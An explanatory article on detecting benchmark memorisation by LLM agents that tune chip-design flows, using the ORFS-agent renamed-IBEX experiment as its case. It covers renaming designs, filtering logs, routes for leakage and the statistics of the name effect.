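# Renaming designs and withholding identifiers to test whether an LLM agent has memorised a benchmark

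## What would it mean for an agent to have memorised a benchmark?

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks on which researchers compare AI systems. It measures ability only as long as the tasks are new to the system. Most benchmarks are public, and language models learn from huge collections of public text, so a test item may appear in a model's training data and the model may later score well on it by recall. Researchers call this data contamination. It is hard to rule out with commercial models because the companies rarely disclose their training data and outsiders cannot search it for the test items.

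An LLM agent is a language model that repeatedly calls tools, reads their results, and acts again. The language model itself is called the backend model, and developers can often replace it without changing the rest of the agent. Because an agent reads files and sometimes searches the web, it can encounter test material during the test as well as before it.

One check is the renamed-design test, in which researchers run the same agent on the same task under its public name and under an invented one, then compare the scores. They replace the identifiers, meaning any text that points to the particular task (its name, file paths, the names of its parts). They may also add a log filter, which keeps the agent from reading log lines that still contain the old identifiers. The name effect is the average score under the public name minus the average under the invented one, with signs set so that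 a positive value means the public name helped. The best-documented case comes from chip design, where Ghose, Kahng and colleagues (2025), in *ORFS-agent*, renamed a small processor and ran their agent on it again.

### The chip-design task

Engineers describe a digital circuit in a programming-like language such as Verilog, and a chain of tools turns that description into a layout that a factory could make. OpenROAD is an open-source set of such tools, and OpenROAD-flow-scripts (ORFS) links them into one automatic flow. Synthesis converts the description into logic gates. Floorplanning then sets the outline of the chip, placement gives every gate a position, clock tree synthesis builds the network that carries the clock signal, and routing draws the wires. A flow run is one pass through the chain with one set of parameters. According to OpenROAD, a flow run for IBEX, the 32-bit processor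 core used as the example in its official tutorial, takes about eight minutes on an eight-core machine.

The parameters matter a good deal. Core utilisation is the percentage of the chip's core area that the cells fill, and the clock period is the time the designer allows for one clock cycle. Other parameters control the padding between cells, the placement density, or how much wiring space the router may assume on each metal layer.

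Two measurements describe the result here, and lower is better for both. Wirelength (WL) is the total length of the routed wires. The effective clock period (ECP) is the target clock period minus the worst timing slack, where slack is the time left over on a signal path before the deadline. Slack turns negative when a signal arrives late. The tutorial's sample run has a target of 17.4 nanoseconds and a worst slack of −0.99, which gives

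ECP = 17.4 − (−0.99) = 18.39 ns.

The chip misses its target, and it would need a clock of about 18.4 nanoseconds to work.

ORFS-agent searches for parameters that improve these numbers. In each round it launches 25 flow runs in parallel (12 for the largest circuit), looks for patterns in the measurements and writes a new batch of settings into the configuration files. When a run hits its time limit before routing ends, the agent uses an estimate from the clock tree stage. The target is WL divided by its value under default settings, the same ratio for ECP, or the sum of both ratios. Ghose and colleagues let the agent tune either four or twelve parameters on three circuits (IBEX, an AES encryption circuit and a JPEG encoder). They laid out each circuit in two manufacturing technologies, the 130-nanometre SKY130HD and the 7-nanometre ASAP7. With twelve parameters, the agent improved on the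 default settings by about 13% on average.

More recent agents do more of the work. *Can AI Agents Really Complete RTL-to-GDS?* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested three agent architectures and four models on running the entire flow with commercial tools. The circuit was PicoRV32, another public processor design, which the models may also have memorised.

### Knowledge, recall and lookup

Suppose the agent does well on IBEX. Three quite different things could have helped it.

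An agent may have general engineering knowledge. In slides for a September 2025 talk, Ghose and colleagues gave two examples: higher core utilisation risks congestion, and a shorter clock period makes timing harder to meet. Such knowledge applies to any circuit, including unpublished ones, and is the agent's intended advantage over a conventional optimiser, which treats the parameters as unlabelled numbers.

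The agent may have stored details of IBEX itself, such as a parameter set that worked well on it. Here, "memorisation" means using such details. A memorised setting raises the score on IBEX but does little to improve results on the next customer's chip.

The agent may instead have looked up the details while it worked, in a file or on a web page. That would be acceptable in ordinary engineering work, but it spoils a benchmark's measurement because the score then depends on whether someone has already published a solution.

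A data set that predates the agent shows how similar the first two can be. Jung, Kahng and colleagues, in *METRICS2.1 and Flow Tuning in the IEEE CEDA Robust Design Flow*, ran the flow 6,710 times on IBEX in SKY130HD while varying core utilisation and the wiring space on three metal layers. As utilisation rose, wirelength fell because the cells sat closer together, but past about 37% it climbed again because the router had to make detours. A competent engineer could predict the shape of that curve for almost any circuit, but the 37% figure is specific to this circuit in this technology, so an agent has to find it by experiment or get it from another source.

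Leakage differs from memorisation. It covers any route by which test material or its answers reach the model, in training or during the run, and a model can receive this material without retaining any usable detail. However, *Leak, Cheat, Repeat* (Balloccu, Schmidtová and colleagues, 2024) points out that training on leaked data can make a comparison unfair even when the model cannot reproduce the test items. A model that fails to recite a benchmark may therefore still have gained from it.

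### What there is to remember

In chip tuning, a model can remember which parts of the parameter space to search. It can't memorise a correct answer, as it could for an exam question, because nobody knows the shortest possible wirelength for IBEX and many parameter sets give good results.

A good region of the parameter space would be the most useful thing for an agent to remember. Besides the 37% figure, Jung and colleagues published the settings that a human expert chose for IBEX in SKY130HD and the best settings that their automatic parameter tuner, AutoTuner, found. The table lists the settings that differ.

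| Setting for IBEX in SKY130HD | Human expert | AutoTuner |
|---|---|---|
| Flatten the design hierarchy | yes | no |
| Padding in global placement | 4 | 2 |
| Padding in detailed placement | 2 | 0 |
| Clock tree cluster size | 30 | 37 |
| Clock tree cluster diameter | 100 | 95 |
| Reduction of routing resources | 0.5 | 0.42 |
| Target placement density | 0.6 | 0.99 |

In the last row, the best result came at a density of 0.99, even though many of the trials at high density failed outright. Those failures would lead a cautious engineer to avoid 0.99, so an agent that tried it first on IBEX would seem to have seen the paper. This would be weak evidence on its own, since a sensible search also tries the ends of each range.

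Configuration files are also public. According to OpenROAD's tutorial, the IBEX folder for SKY130HD contains the design's default settings, its timing constraints, an AutoTuner file and metrics files. For AES in the same technology, OpenROAD's *Instructions for AutoTuner with Ray* lists sample search ranges, including a clock period between 1.0 and 3.7439 nanoseconds. A range like this is not a solution, but it saves the agent many useless trials.

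Typical result values are the third kind of material. An agent that knows what others have achieved on a circuit can tell whether its own result is poor and whether to keep searching. But these values go out of date. In their 2021 paper, Jung and colleagues give a hand-tuned reference for IBEX in SKY130HD with an effective clock period of 17.8 nanoseconds. Ghose and colleagues got 11.54 nanoseconds from the default settings of a later version of the flow.

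The ORFS-agent paper has itself added to the solutions a model could memorise. Its appendix lists all twelve parameters of a run on IBEX in ASAP7 with a newer backend model, Claude Sonnet 4, which reached a wirelength of 86,397 micrometres against 115,285 for the default settings. Any model whose training data includes the paper may now have memorised these settings, which are very good for wirelength on that circuit. Reusing them would ruin the effective clock period, however, which was 4,152 picoseconds in that run against 1,361 with the defaults. The run also used a core utilisation of 69%, far from the 37% that suited IBEX in SKY130HD. To be useful, a memorised solution therefore has to match the technology and the objective as well as the circuit.

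Even an agent whose memory matches the task may not reproduce the published number. Jung and colleagues cite earlier work in which noise in the tools moved routed wirelength by more than 10%. Memory is therefore most likely to help by starting the agent in a good region, so that it needs fewer flow runs to reach a given score. An agent without the memory may reach the same score given enough runs, so recall would probably show most clearly in the early rounds.

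### How the material could reach the model

The simplest route to memorisation is **public text in training**, and these circuits were exposed to it. IBEX, AES and JPEG are public designs, and their configurations are in a public code repository. Jung and colleagues also deposited the complete data from their experiments in a public archive, with the parameter settings and software versions needed to repeat them. All of this was online years before the backend model in the main ORFS-agent experiments, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet dated October 2024. That does not establish whether the model retained any of it, but ORFS-agent did provide a cue for recall by including the names of the circuit and the technology in every call to the model.

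Ghose and colleagues ask whether the model is "simply caching or memorizing what it observes", and they mention that other OpenROAD users may be testing Claude models on similar outputs. The worry is that those users' tuning logs could reach the provider and enter the training data, so that the model appears skilled when it is recalling their results.

Balloccu and colleagues reviewed 212 papers that evaluated OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in the first year after ChatGPT's release. Ninety of them had used the ChatGPT web interface, where OpenAI's policy allowed it to train on what users typed, and these exposed an estimated 4.7 million samples from 263 datasets. For this estimate, the reviewers counted the whole dataset whenever a paper did not mention sampling. Such data may be better training material than a web page, since researchers supply the test items together with instructions for solving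 them. It is also harder to filter out, since researchers often reword or shorten the items. The review does not establish that OpenAI trained on any of the samples.

The count of exposed samples excludes data that researchers sent through the API, because OpenAI's policy was not to train on it. This matters for agents, which normally run through an API. Anthropic's Commercial Terms of June 2025 similarly bar the company from training models on customers' content, according to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Commercial Terms*. Anthropic may train on consumer chats unless the user opts out, and ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Terms* notes that even then it may still use feedback and conversations flagged for safety review. The rule depends on the type of account. Anthropic's consumer terms for the United Kingdom place API keys under the Commercial Terms when someone uses them on behalf of an organisation.

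For business API traffic, then, Anthropic's terms prohibit the route that ORFS-agent raises as a concern. The route stays open for an engineer who pastes an IBEX log into a consumer chat with the training setting on. Terms are also limited evidence of what companies do. Terms.Law, which compares those of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, warns that its table reflects published terms and makes no factual claim about actual practice. Excluding this route for another provider requires checking the terms for the exact service and date.

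A dated model version keeps the same weights, so the October 2024 version of Claude could not learn from sessions that took place after its training, including the ORFS-agent team's own. A later model could learn from those sessions if the provider trained it on them.

In the debate about benchmarks, "caching" can only sensibly mean recalling answers, but it is easily confused with the prompt caching that many providers offer. An agent sends the same long opening text with call after call, and the provider can keep its intermediate calculations for that text and reuse them. The model still generates each reply anew. The stored calculations derive entirely from text already in the prompt, so they make the call cheaper and faster without adding any knowledge of IBEX.

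Files left over from earlier runs can also leak results to the agent. The flow writes logs, reports and results into folders named after the technology and the design, and it can generally resume from a partial run. Unless someone deletes these files, they are still there when the next experiment begins. The agent needs the logs of its current experiment as feedback, but logs from a previous experiment are leakage. Ghose and colleagues gave parallel runs separate folders and moved the output elsewhere after every round to avoid contamination. Moving files protects the test only if the agent cannot open the new location.

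Tool developers sometimes keep old output on purpose. Antmicro's *Multi objective optimization for AutoTuner in OpenROAD* (2026) describes "stage result caching", which runs a stage such as synthesis once and copies the result into each later run. Caching saves time, and the cached result contains no good parameter settings. It could still undermine a renamed-design test, because a circuit synthesised under its public name would still contain the old identifiers.

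The people who write an agent's instructions often know the benchmark well, and their hints can pass that knowledge to the agent. ORFS-agent, for example, receives suggested ranges for its parameters. In their slides, Ghose and colleagues list leakage of such prior knowledge about the test cases as a threat to validity. Their remedy is to keep the hints coarse and leave out known recipes. A hint that fits the IBEX circuit too closely would help the agent whatever the circuit was called, so renaming the circuit would not expose the hint.

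An agent with web access does not need to have memorised a benchmark, because it can search for the tutorial, the data archive and the published parameter sets. The ORFS-agent tools that Ghose and colleagues describe analyse data and propose new settings but do not search the web, although the team plans to add access to documentation and previously published results. Once an agent has such access, researchers cannot tell from its score alone whether it looked up information or recalled it, so they need a record of its queries and the pages it opened.

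## How is a renamed-design test built?

A renamed-design test needs two copies of one experiment that differ only in the names they use. Preparing them takes some care because a circuit's name appears in many files besides the prompt, and renaming can change the design tools' output even when no agent is involved.

In an invented example, `fastmul` is a small multiplier circuit that has been on a public code site for years, and an agent tunes it very well in the SKY130HD technology. To find out whether the agent is recalling the circuit, researchers make a copy called `blk7` and run the agent on both.

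### Finding the names

Ghose and colleagues name the circuit and the technology in the prompt, and also give the circuit's default wirelength as a baseline. They also published these baselines in a table, so a model that had memorised the table could recognise the circuit from the number alone. The researchers can avoid this by giving the agent only the ratio of its result to the baseline, in both versions of the test.

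The configuration file comes next. OpenROAD requires four entries in it: the technology, the top-level module (the block that contains all the others), the path to the Verilog files and the path to the timing constraints. VLSIDA's *Porting Designs*, a tutorial on adding circuits to the flow, gives the field names. For `fastmul` the two versions would look like this:

| Field | Public version | Renamed version |
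|---|---|---|
| `DESIGN_NICKNAME` | `fastmul` | `blk7` |
| `DESIGN_NAME` | `fastmul_top` | `blk7_top` |
| `PLATFORM` | `sky130hd` | `sky130hd` |
| `VERILOG_FILES` | `designs/src/fastmul/*.v` | `designs/src/blk7/*.v` |
| `SDC_FILE` | `designs/sky130hd/fastmul/constraint.sdc` | `designs/sky130hd/blk7/constraint.sdc` |
| `CORE_UTILIZATION` | `40` | `40` |
| `current_design` (in the constraint file) | `fastmul_top` | `blk7_top` |

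The test needs to change more than `DESIGN_NICKNAME`, which according to OpenROAD only sets the name of the output folder. If nothing else changes, the old module name stays in the circuit and in the reports. The constraint file's `current_design` line and clock definition also need attention. In OpenROAD's tutorial, the clock definition for IBEX has a clock called `core_clock`, an input called `clk_i` and a period of 17.4 nanoseconds, and a model that knows the file might recognise the design from that combination.

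An agent with access to the file system can find more clues. The command that starts a flow run contains the path to the configuration file, and the flow's main Makefile lists the paths of other public designs. *Porting Designs* also calls for a file named `rules-base.json`, which sets limits on some of the circuit's metrics and so roughly indicates the expected results. It is safest to give the agent a working folder that contains one design and no reference results.

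The circuit description also names its instances, which are the individual copies of gates and blocks, and its nets, which are the wires between them. If `fastmul` has a block called `booth_enc` and a net called `partial_sum`, an engineer would guess that it is a multiplier even if the top-level module were renamed. Comments and licence headers in the Verilog files often name the project.

Some agents also keep notes from one design to the next. Cuyckens, Jivanescu and colleagues (2027), in *ARES*, built an agent that rewrites circuit descriptions and keeps a file of lessons. They strip design-specific names from the engineered version of that file so that a lesson applies to any circuit with the same structure. In a renamed-design test, such a memory should start empty, or at least identical, for the original and renamed designs.

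### Replacing them

The researchers then make one table of old and new names and apply it everywhere, so that `fastmul_top` becomes `blk7_top` in the prompt, the files and the logs. For instances and nets, they can use the scheme from *Revisiting Inherent Noise Floors for Interconnect Prediction* (Chan, Kahng and Woo, 2020), in which each new name is `INST_` or `NET_` followed by a random number. The script should replace only whole names, and longer names before shorter ones. Otherwise, if a circuit has a block called `core`, the script would also replace the word "core" in every log line about core area.

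Hiding the technology takes much more work. The names of the standard cells reveal it. For example, a buffer in the tutorial's SKY130HD layout is called `sky130_fd_sc_hd__clkbuf_1`. When Chan and colleagues renamed the cell types, they had to change both the Verilog and the library files that describe each cell's shape and timing. Most tests of memorisation can leave the technology visible, since an engineer would always know it.

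The new name should be unremarkable. Ghose and colleagues called their circuit `obfs`, which a model could easily interpret as "obfuscated". If the name signals a test, the model may behave differently, and the comparison would then measure the effect of that signal as well as recall.

New file names should also sort in the same order as the old ones. The sample configuration in *Porting Designs* collects the Verilog files and sorts them by name, so renaming them can change the order in which the tools read the circuit. Order affects the output of some tools. When Chan and colleagues shuffled the lines of a circuit description without changing any names, the wirelength from one commercial tool varied by up to 7%.

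After the replacement, the researchers need to check that the circuit still does the same thing. A quick check is to apply the table in reverse and confirm that the result matches the original files exactly, but this is not enough on its own. Suppose the script changes `partial_sum` to `NET_204` everywhere except in one connection between two blocks. Verilog usually treats an undeclared name in that position as a new one-bit wire, so the tools may give only a warning and lay out a broken multiplier. The reverse check would still pass, because the missed name already matches the original.

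Formal equivalence checking catches this error. A formal tool tries to prove that two circuits give the same outputs for every possible sequence of inputs, whereas a simulation tests only a sample. Cuyckens and colleagues require every edit their agent makes to pass both a long random simulation and a sequential equivalence check against the original before it counts, and they verify the circuit again after synthesis. They do this to catch the agent's mistakes, but the same procedure works for mistakes by a renaming script. The equivalence tool will need the table of names so that it can match the inputs and outputs of the two circuits.

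The flow's own equivalence option checks the logic after the tools have repaired timing problems. It compares two stages of the same run, so it would not detect an error that was already in the circuit at the start.

### Filtering what the agent reads

If the renaming is complete and the flow starts from the renamed files, the logs should contain only new names. In practice some old ones tend to survive, in a comment that a tool copies into its output or in a file that the script missed. Part of a log for the example might read, with the format taken from OpenROAD's tutorial:

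```
Public version
[INFO] Writing out GDS/OAS 'results/sky130hd/fastmul/base/6_1_merged.gds'
Design area 4120 u^2 40% utilization.
worst slack -0.21

Renamed version
[INFO] Writing out GDS/OAS 'results/sky130hd/blk7/base/6_1_merged.gds'
Design area 4120 u^2 40% utilization.
worst slack -0.21
```

Only the path differs. The measurements are the same here, although in a real test they may not be.

The weakest log filter is an instruction not to search for the old name. It works only if the agent obeys, and it tells the agent that an old name exists, if not the name itself. A rule built into the search tool is harder to get around, but an agent that can open a whole log file doesn't need to search it. Ghose and colleagues restricted their agent's searches of log output that refers to the original name or to identifiers in the circuit.

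A **filter on known strings** sits between the tools and the agent and replaces each old name on its list with the new one. Replacing names is better than deleting whole lines, because a line about a slow signal path contains pin names but also the delay, which the agent needs. The filter catches only the strings that somebody thought to list. It would miss `fmul` if the list had only `fastmul`, and it would miss the name of the circuit's author in a copied comment if nobody had listed it.

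A **whitelist** gives the agent only a fixed set of fields extracted from the log, such as the design area, the utilisation, the worst slack and whether the run finished. A field that holds only a number can't leak an old name. The labels must also be fixed in advance, because some of the flow's metric labels include the name of a net. The numbers can still identify the design, since an area or a wirelength may match a published result. A whitelist also withholds useful text, so when a run fails with an error message that nobody anticipated, the agent learns only that it failed.

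The strict form takes a lot of work to build. *SABLE* (Li and Kim, 2026) is an example, although it was built for a different purpose, to let commercial language models tune analog circuits without exposing a chip manufacturer's confidential process data. The model has no direct access to the design tools. It returns new parameter values, and a program on the trusted side checks the names and format, runs the simulation, decides whether the circuit passes, and sends back a cleaned summary. The program may call only 28 functions in the design software. For each device in the circuit, the model can receive at most 20 kinds of measurement, and neutral aliases replace the manufacturer's cell names.

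Some free text, such as error messages, still has to go back to the model, and SABLE filters it for known identifier patterns. The filter covers every route by which text returns, including the model's own earlier reasoning when the program puts it back into the prompt. Li and Kim acknowledge that an identifier that matches no pattern can get through, and they rely mainly on the whitelists.

They also tested their filter by planting invented marker strings, one for each class of protected material, and searching the final text sent to the model for them. No marker or other protected string got through in eight fixed probes, two readings of the real circuits, or ten sessions in which another language model invented new attacks for eight turns. Researchers who rename a benchmark can run a similar check with little effort. They can put a nonsense word in a comment, a net name and a file path,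 run the flow once, and search everything the agent received for those words and for `fastmul`.

An agent can apparently still work behind such a filter. In the main experiments, 7 of 11 models completed an oscillator task and 4 of 11 completed a harder amplifier task. Li and Kim had no unfiltered run for comparison, so the filter's effect on performance is unknown. One of their side experiments shows the risk of filtering too much. When they cut off one group of measurements, the run passed after two rounds instead of three, but only because the program no longer checked the requirements that depended on those measurements. The researchers should therefore calculate the final score from the complete results, outside the filter.

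Researchers must filter the logs of both versions. If the agent reads full logs for `fastmul` but filtered logs for `blk7`, it may do worse on `blk7` because of the missing information. A whitelist makes this easy because it returns the same fields for both versions. If the filter deletes lines instead, the researchers must also delete the corresponding lines from the public version's logs.

### Running both versions

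Both versions need the same backend model, tools, time limits and number of flow runs. The number of flow runs matters because an agent's score is normally the best result it found. Layout results are noisy, so the best of 600 runs will tend to beat the best of 300 even if the agent learns nothing from them.

It also helps to alternate runs of the two versions, because a commercial model can change or fail from one week to the next. In Li and Kim's study, one model's outcome differed across five days for reasons related to the provider's service. If all the `fastmul` runs came before such a change and all the `blk7` runs came after it, the change would look like an effect of the name.

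The most easily forgotten control is a run of the default settings under both names, without the agent. It is needed because renaming alone can change the layout. For example, a placement tool may sort cells by name or use names to break ties. A small difference early in the flow can then grow, as each later stage builds on the one before.

Andrew Kahng, also an ORFS-agent researcher, and Stefanus Mantik studied how renaming affects design tools in 2002. According to Chan and colleagues, renaming alone changed the routed wirelength from Cadence's tools by up to 7%, and swapping the names of instances at the same level of the design changed it by up to 12%. These changes are large compared with ORFS-agent's average gain of about 13%. If renaming a design changes the agent's result by a few percent, the tools alone could account for the difference.

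Newer tools seem to be less sensitive. Chan and colleagues repeated the tests in 2020 on two leading commercial tools, which they could not name for licensing reasons. Renaming did not affect one of them. The other's wirelength varied by up to 2.5% across 100 renamed copies of an AES circuit, but its results also varied when they reran it with nothing changed, so renaming may not account for all of the 2.5%. None of these tests used OpenROAD, so its sensitivity has to be measured with default runs of the version used in the experiment.

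The control needs at least one default run under each name. A better control uses about ten renamed copies, each with different random numbers in its instance and net names, with a default run on every copy. If the result for `fastmul` falls within the range of results for the renamed copies, there is no sign that the public name affects the tools' output. The range also shows roughly how large a name effect must be to be distinguishable from the variation between copies.

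But the default settings are only one point in the parameter space, and renaming may affect the tools' results differently at other points. So the researchers should also run the best settings from each version under the other name, without the agent. Both sets will probably score slightly worse there, because the agent chose them as the best of many noisy results. If the `fastmul` settings do just as well on `blk7`, the agent could have reached that score under the new name but didn't find the settings for it.

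### How much to conceal

Renaming the circuit is only the mildest form of concealment. Researchers can go further, and each step removes some possible cues for recall.

| What they hide | Change in the example | What the agent can still use |
|---|---|---|
| Design name | `fastmul` becomes `blk7` in the prompt, configuration and paths | Names such as `booth_enc`, and all numbers |
| All identifiers | Every module, instance, net, port and file gets a new name | Parameter names, numbers and the circuit's structure |
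| Parameter names | `CORE_UTILIZATION` becomes `x1` | Ranges, settings and results |
| Numerical values | Settings run from 0 to 1, and results become ratios | The pattern of better and worse results |

For a test of memorisation, it is usually best to hide all of the design's identifiers but keep the parameter names. Hiding only the design name makes a name effect near zero hard to interpret, because the model could have recognised the design from another identifier, such as `booth_enc`. Without the parameter names, an agent that tunes `x1` can't apply the general rule that high core utilisation risks congestion, so a lower score would reflect lost engineering knowledge as well as lost recall.

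Numerical values are a harder choice because disguising settings removes more useful information than disguising results. Turning wirelengths into ratios removes a good clue to the design's identity and little that the agent needs. Rescaling the settings would stop the agent from reusing a memorised utilisation of 37%, but it would also hide that 95% is dangerously full. Researchers who want to rescale the settings should do so under both the original and the new name, so that the agent loses the same knowledge in each case.

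### Calculating the name effect

Written as a formula, the name effect is

N = s × (average under the public name − average under the new name)

Here s is +1 if higher scores are better and −1 if lower scores are better. Suppose the agent reaches an average wirelength of 44,000 micrometres on `fastmul` and 45,100 on `blk7`. Lower is better, so

N = −1 × (44,000 − 45,100) = 1,100 micrometres.

The public name seems to have helped. But suppose the default settings, with no agent, give 50,000 micrometres for `fastmul` and 50,600 for `blk7`. Some of the difference was there before the agent did anything. Dividing each average by the default result under the same name gives an adjusted effect:

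N(adjusted) = 45,100/50,600 − 44,000/50,000 = 0.891 − 0.880 = 0.011

The adjusted effect is about 1.1% of the default wirelength, compared with 2.2% before the adjustment, so about half of the apparent advantage came from the tools. The adjustment is rough because it assumes that renaming shifts tuned layouts by the same proportion as default ones.

Whether even the full 1,100 micrometres means anything depends on the run-to-run spread. If repeated experiments under one name have a standard deviation of 1,000 micrometres, and the researchers repeat each version n times, the standard error of N is

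1,000 × √(2/n).

With five repeats of each version, the standard error of the effect is about 630 micrometres, so an effect of 1,100 micrometres could quite easily be chance. With twenty repeats, the standard error falls to about 320, and chance becomes an unlikely explanation. A repeat is the agent's whole search from a fresh start. The hundreds of flow runs within one search don't count as separate repeats, because the agent chooses each batch based on the earlier ones.

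Since recall would probably show most clearly in the early rounds, the researchers should also calculate N after each round, using the best result so far.

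## What did the ORFS-agent test find, and how firm is it?

In the ORFS-agent test, the agent tuned the renamed IBEX processor about as well as the original, so there is no sign that knowing the name helped it. But the experiment was small and can't rule out a name effect of a percent or more, which would be a sizeable part of the agent's total gain from tuning.

### What the researchers changed

Ghose and colleagues posted their paper in June 2025 and revised it that August. The renaming test is in an appendix to the revised version. A longer version for a journal repeats the numbers and adds newer models.

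The test used the IBEX circuit in the ASAP7 technology. The researchers renamed the circuit `obfs` in the agent's input and gave the top-level module the same name in the configuration settings, but they kept the technology's real name. They then recorded the agent's results after 5, 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30 rounds, as they had for the circuit under its original name.

They did this in two setups. In one, the agent tuned four parameters without tools, so the language model read the earlier results in its prompt and chose every new value itself. In the other, it tuned twelve parameters and could call functions for analysing data and proposing settings. One of these functions fits a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the results of untried settings from the results so far. Recall could affect the choices more in the setup without tools, because no numerical optimiser helps select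 the values.

The paper does not explain how the researchers kept the agent from searching the logs for the old identifiers. They may have put an instruction in the prompt or built a rule into the search function. The README in Ghose and colleagues' public code lists AES, IBEX and JPEG as the available designs and mentions neither a renamed design nor a log filter, although the scripts may contain one.

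A weak restriction may have mattered little here, because the agent normally works from measurements. After each round, a fixed program collects the results from structured files into one table before the model analyses anything. In their conference slides, Ghose and colleagues add that the model receives log text as short summaries. A summary can still contain a name, but it has much less text than a full log.

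### Four parameters, no tools

Wirelength and effective clock period can move in opposite directions, so it helps to combine them, as the agent's own target does:

F = WL/115,285 + ECP/1,361

The two constants are the default results for IBEX in ASAP7, in micrometres and picoseconds. The default layout therefore scores exactly 2, and lower is better. After 30 rounds on `obfs`, the agent had a wirelength of 112,645 and an effective clock period of 1,273, which gives

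F = 0.977 + 0.935 = 1.912.

The table shows four of the six checkpoints for the renamed circuit, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the backend model.

| Rounds on `obfs` | WL (µm) | ECP (ps) | F |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 110,605 | 1,311 | 1.923 |
| 10 | 113,186 | 1,304 | 1.940 |
| 25 | 110,965 | 1,283 | 1.905 |
| 30 | 112,645 | 1,273 | 1.912 |

Over all six checkpoints, the average F is 1.917 for `obfs` and 1.922 for IBEX. The name effect is therefore

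N = −1 × (1.922 − 1.917) = −0.005.

The difference is about −0.25% of F, meaning the agent did slightly better without the public name. Comparing the two circuits checkpoint by checkpoint gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly −1.0% to +0.5%. On these figures, the public name could have helped by at most half a percent, which is about an eighth of the agent's improvement over the default settings.

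This result looks fairly precise, but the interval is valid only if every checkpoint comes from a separate search, which seems doubtful. The repeated runs under the public name help show why.

### The ten repeats

Ghose and colleagues ran the agent on IBEX ten times in each setting, always using the design's public name. From each search, they report only the layout with the lowest effective clock period among the last 25 flow runs.

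| Repeat | WL, 4 parameters | ECP | F | WL, 12 parameters | ECP | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 116,479 | 1,290 | 1.958 | 102,289 | 1,288 | 1.834 |
| 2 | 110,232 | 1,286 | 1.901 | 102,677 | 1,285 | 1.835 |
| 3 | 121,092 | 1,287 | 1.996 | 104,200 | 1,254 | 1.825 |
| 4 | 114,576 | 1,287 | 1.939 | 103,384 | 1,270 | 1.830 |
| 5 | 109,107 | 1,303 | 1.904 | 104,922 | 1,268 | 1.842 |
| 6 | 111,054 | 1,275 | 1.900 | 102,874 | 1,269 | 1.825 |
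| 7 | 116,722 | 1,279 | 1.952 | 103,982 | 1,289 | 1.849 |
| 8 | 115,933 | 1,281 | 1.947 | 103,581 | 1,275 | 1.835 |
| 9 | 109,230 | 1,309 | 1.909 | 106,742 | 1,248 | 1.843 |
| 10 | 109,342 | 1,299 | 1.903 | 105,864 | 1,252 | 1.838 |
| Average | 113,377 | 1,290 | 1.931 | 104,052 | 1,270 | 1.836 |

With four parameters, F has a standard deviation of 0.033, or 1.7% of its average. That is large for an agent that improves on the default settings by only about 3.5% on average. Repeat 3 barely beat the default. Repeat 4 has exactly the same wirelength and clock period as the combined-target run in the paper's main results, so it is probably the same run, and the table may contain only nine new runs.

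With twelve parameters, the standard deviation of F is 0.008, or 0.4%. Wirelength and clock period each vary by more than 1%, but they tend to offset each other. Repeat 9, for example, has the shortest clock period of the ten and the longest wirelength. A sum of the two is therefore much steadier than either alone, which is a good reason to use F for the comparison.

Choosing the layout with the lowest clock period from each search probably adds to the spread, because it ignores wirelength, which ranges from 109,107 to 121,092 with four parameters. Choosing the layout with the lowest F instead would probably make the repeats agree more closely. A renamed-design test needs fewer runs when the score used to select layouts is also the score being compared.

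### Six searches or one?

The results at 5, 10 and 30 rounds would count as repeats only if they came from three separate searches. They could instead come from one search that the researchers checked at each of those points.

Several signs suggest that Ghose and colleagues ran one search per name. In the journal version, they call the corresponding tables for IBEX "trajectory tables". The clock periods for `obfs` also fall at every checkpoint listed above, from 1,311 to 1,273 picoseconds, while the wirelength goes up and down. A single search would produce this pattern if they reported the layout with the shortest clock period so far. Separate searches would also tend to improve with more rounds, but the repeats vary by about 11 picoseconds, so a longer search should sometimes have come out worse than a shorter one.

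The differences between the two names also vary suspiciously little. Two independent runs with a spread of 1.7% typically differ by about 2.4% in either direction, but the confidence interval of −1.0% to +0.5% implies that the differences vary by only about 0.7% from checkpoint to checkpoint. That would be an unusual coincidence for twelve independent searches.

If there was only one search under each name, the uncertainty is much greater. The standard error of the difference is then roughly

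1.7% × √2 = 2.4%,

and the 95% interval extends nearly 5% either way. The agent's whole improvement over the default was about 4%, so a single pair of searches could miss even a name effect as large as that. The four-parameter result is reassuring if the searches were separate and says very little if they weren't. The researchers could settle this by publishing the logs.

### Twelve parameters, with tools

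The twelve-parameter test should be more informative because its repeats agree so closely. On the renamed circuit, F was about 1.839 after 25 rounds and 1.830 after 30. Whether this is good or bad depends on which IBEX result it is compared with, so the following table compares the 30-round result with several results under the public name.

| Result for IBEX, 12 parameters | F | `obfs` after 30 rounds, by comparison |
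|---|---|---|
| Average of the ten repeats | 1.836 | 0.3% better |
| Main run, told to minimise clock period | 1.833 | 0.1% better |
| Main run, told to minimise both | 1.812 | 1.0% worse |
| Main run, told to minimise wirelength | 1.783 | 2.6% worse |

Both results for `obfs` fall inside the ten repeats' range of 1.825 to 1.849, so this comparison shows no effect from hiding the name. Compared instead with the paper's headline result, a single run with F = 1.812, the agent did 1.0% worse after 30 rounds and about 1.4% worse after 25 with the name hidden, which would suggest a little memorisation.

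The headline run scored better than all ten repeats, and about three standard deviations better than their average. Ten runs usually make a better comparison than one, but a gap this large would be odd if all eleven had been chosen in the same way. The gap is not simply luck, and the selection rule probably explains it. A layout chosen for its short clock period usually has longer wires than one chosen for balance, which raises F. The repeats' average F is almost the same as that of the main run that tried to minimise the clock period alone.

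The last row of the table shows why single runs should be read with caution. The agent told to minimise only wirelength got a better combined score than the agent told to minimise the combined score. The default clock period left room for improvement, and the wirelength agent improved it by 6% even though it wasn't told to. So the headline run is not the best the agent could do on IBEX, and a small gap between it and another run can occur without memorisation.

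Ghose and colleagues ran the agent twenty more times on IBEX with twelve parameters and ranked the results from worst to best, separately for wirelength and clock period. When the agent targeted both, the tenth-worst wirelength was 102,178 and the tenth-worst clock period was 1,259. The headline run had 102,205 and 1,260, so it was typical by this standard.

The renamed circuit's 30-round result, 103,244 and 1,272, falls between the fifth-worst and tenth-worst of the twenty runs under the public name on both measurements. That is somewhat below average but ordinary.

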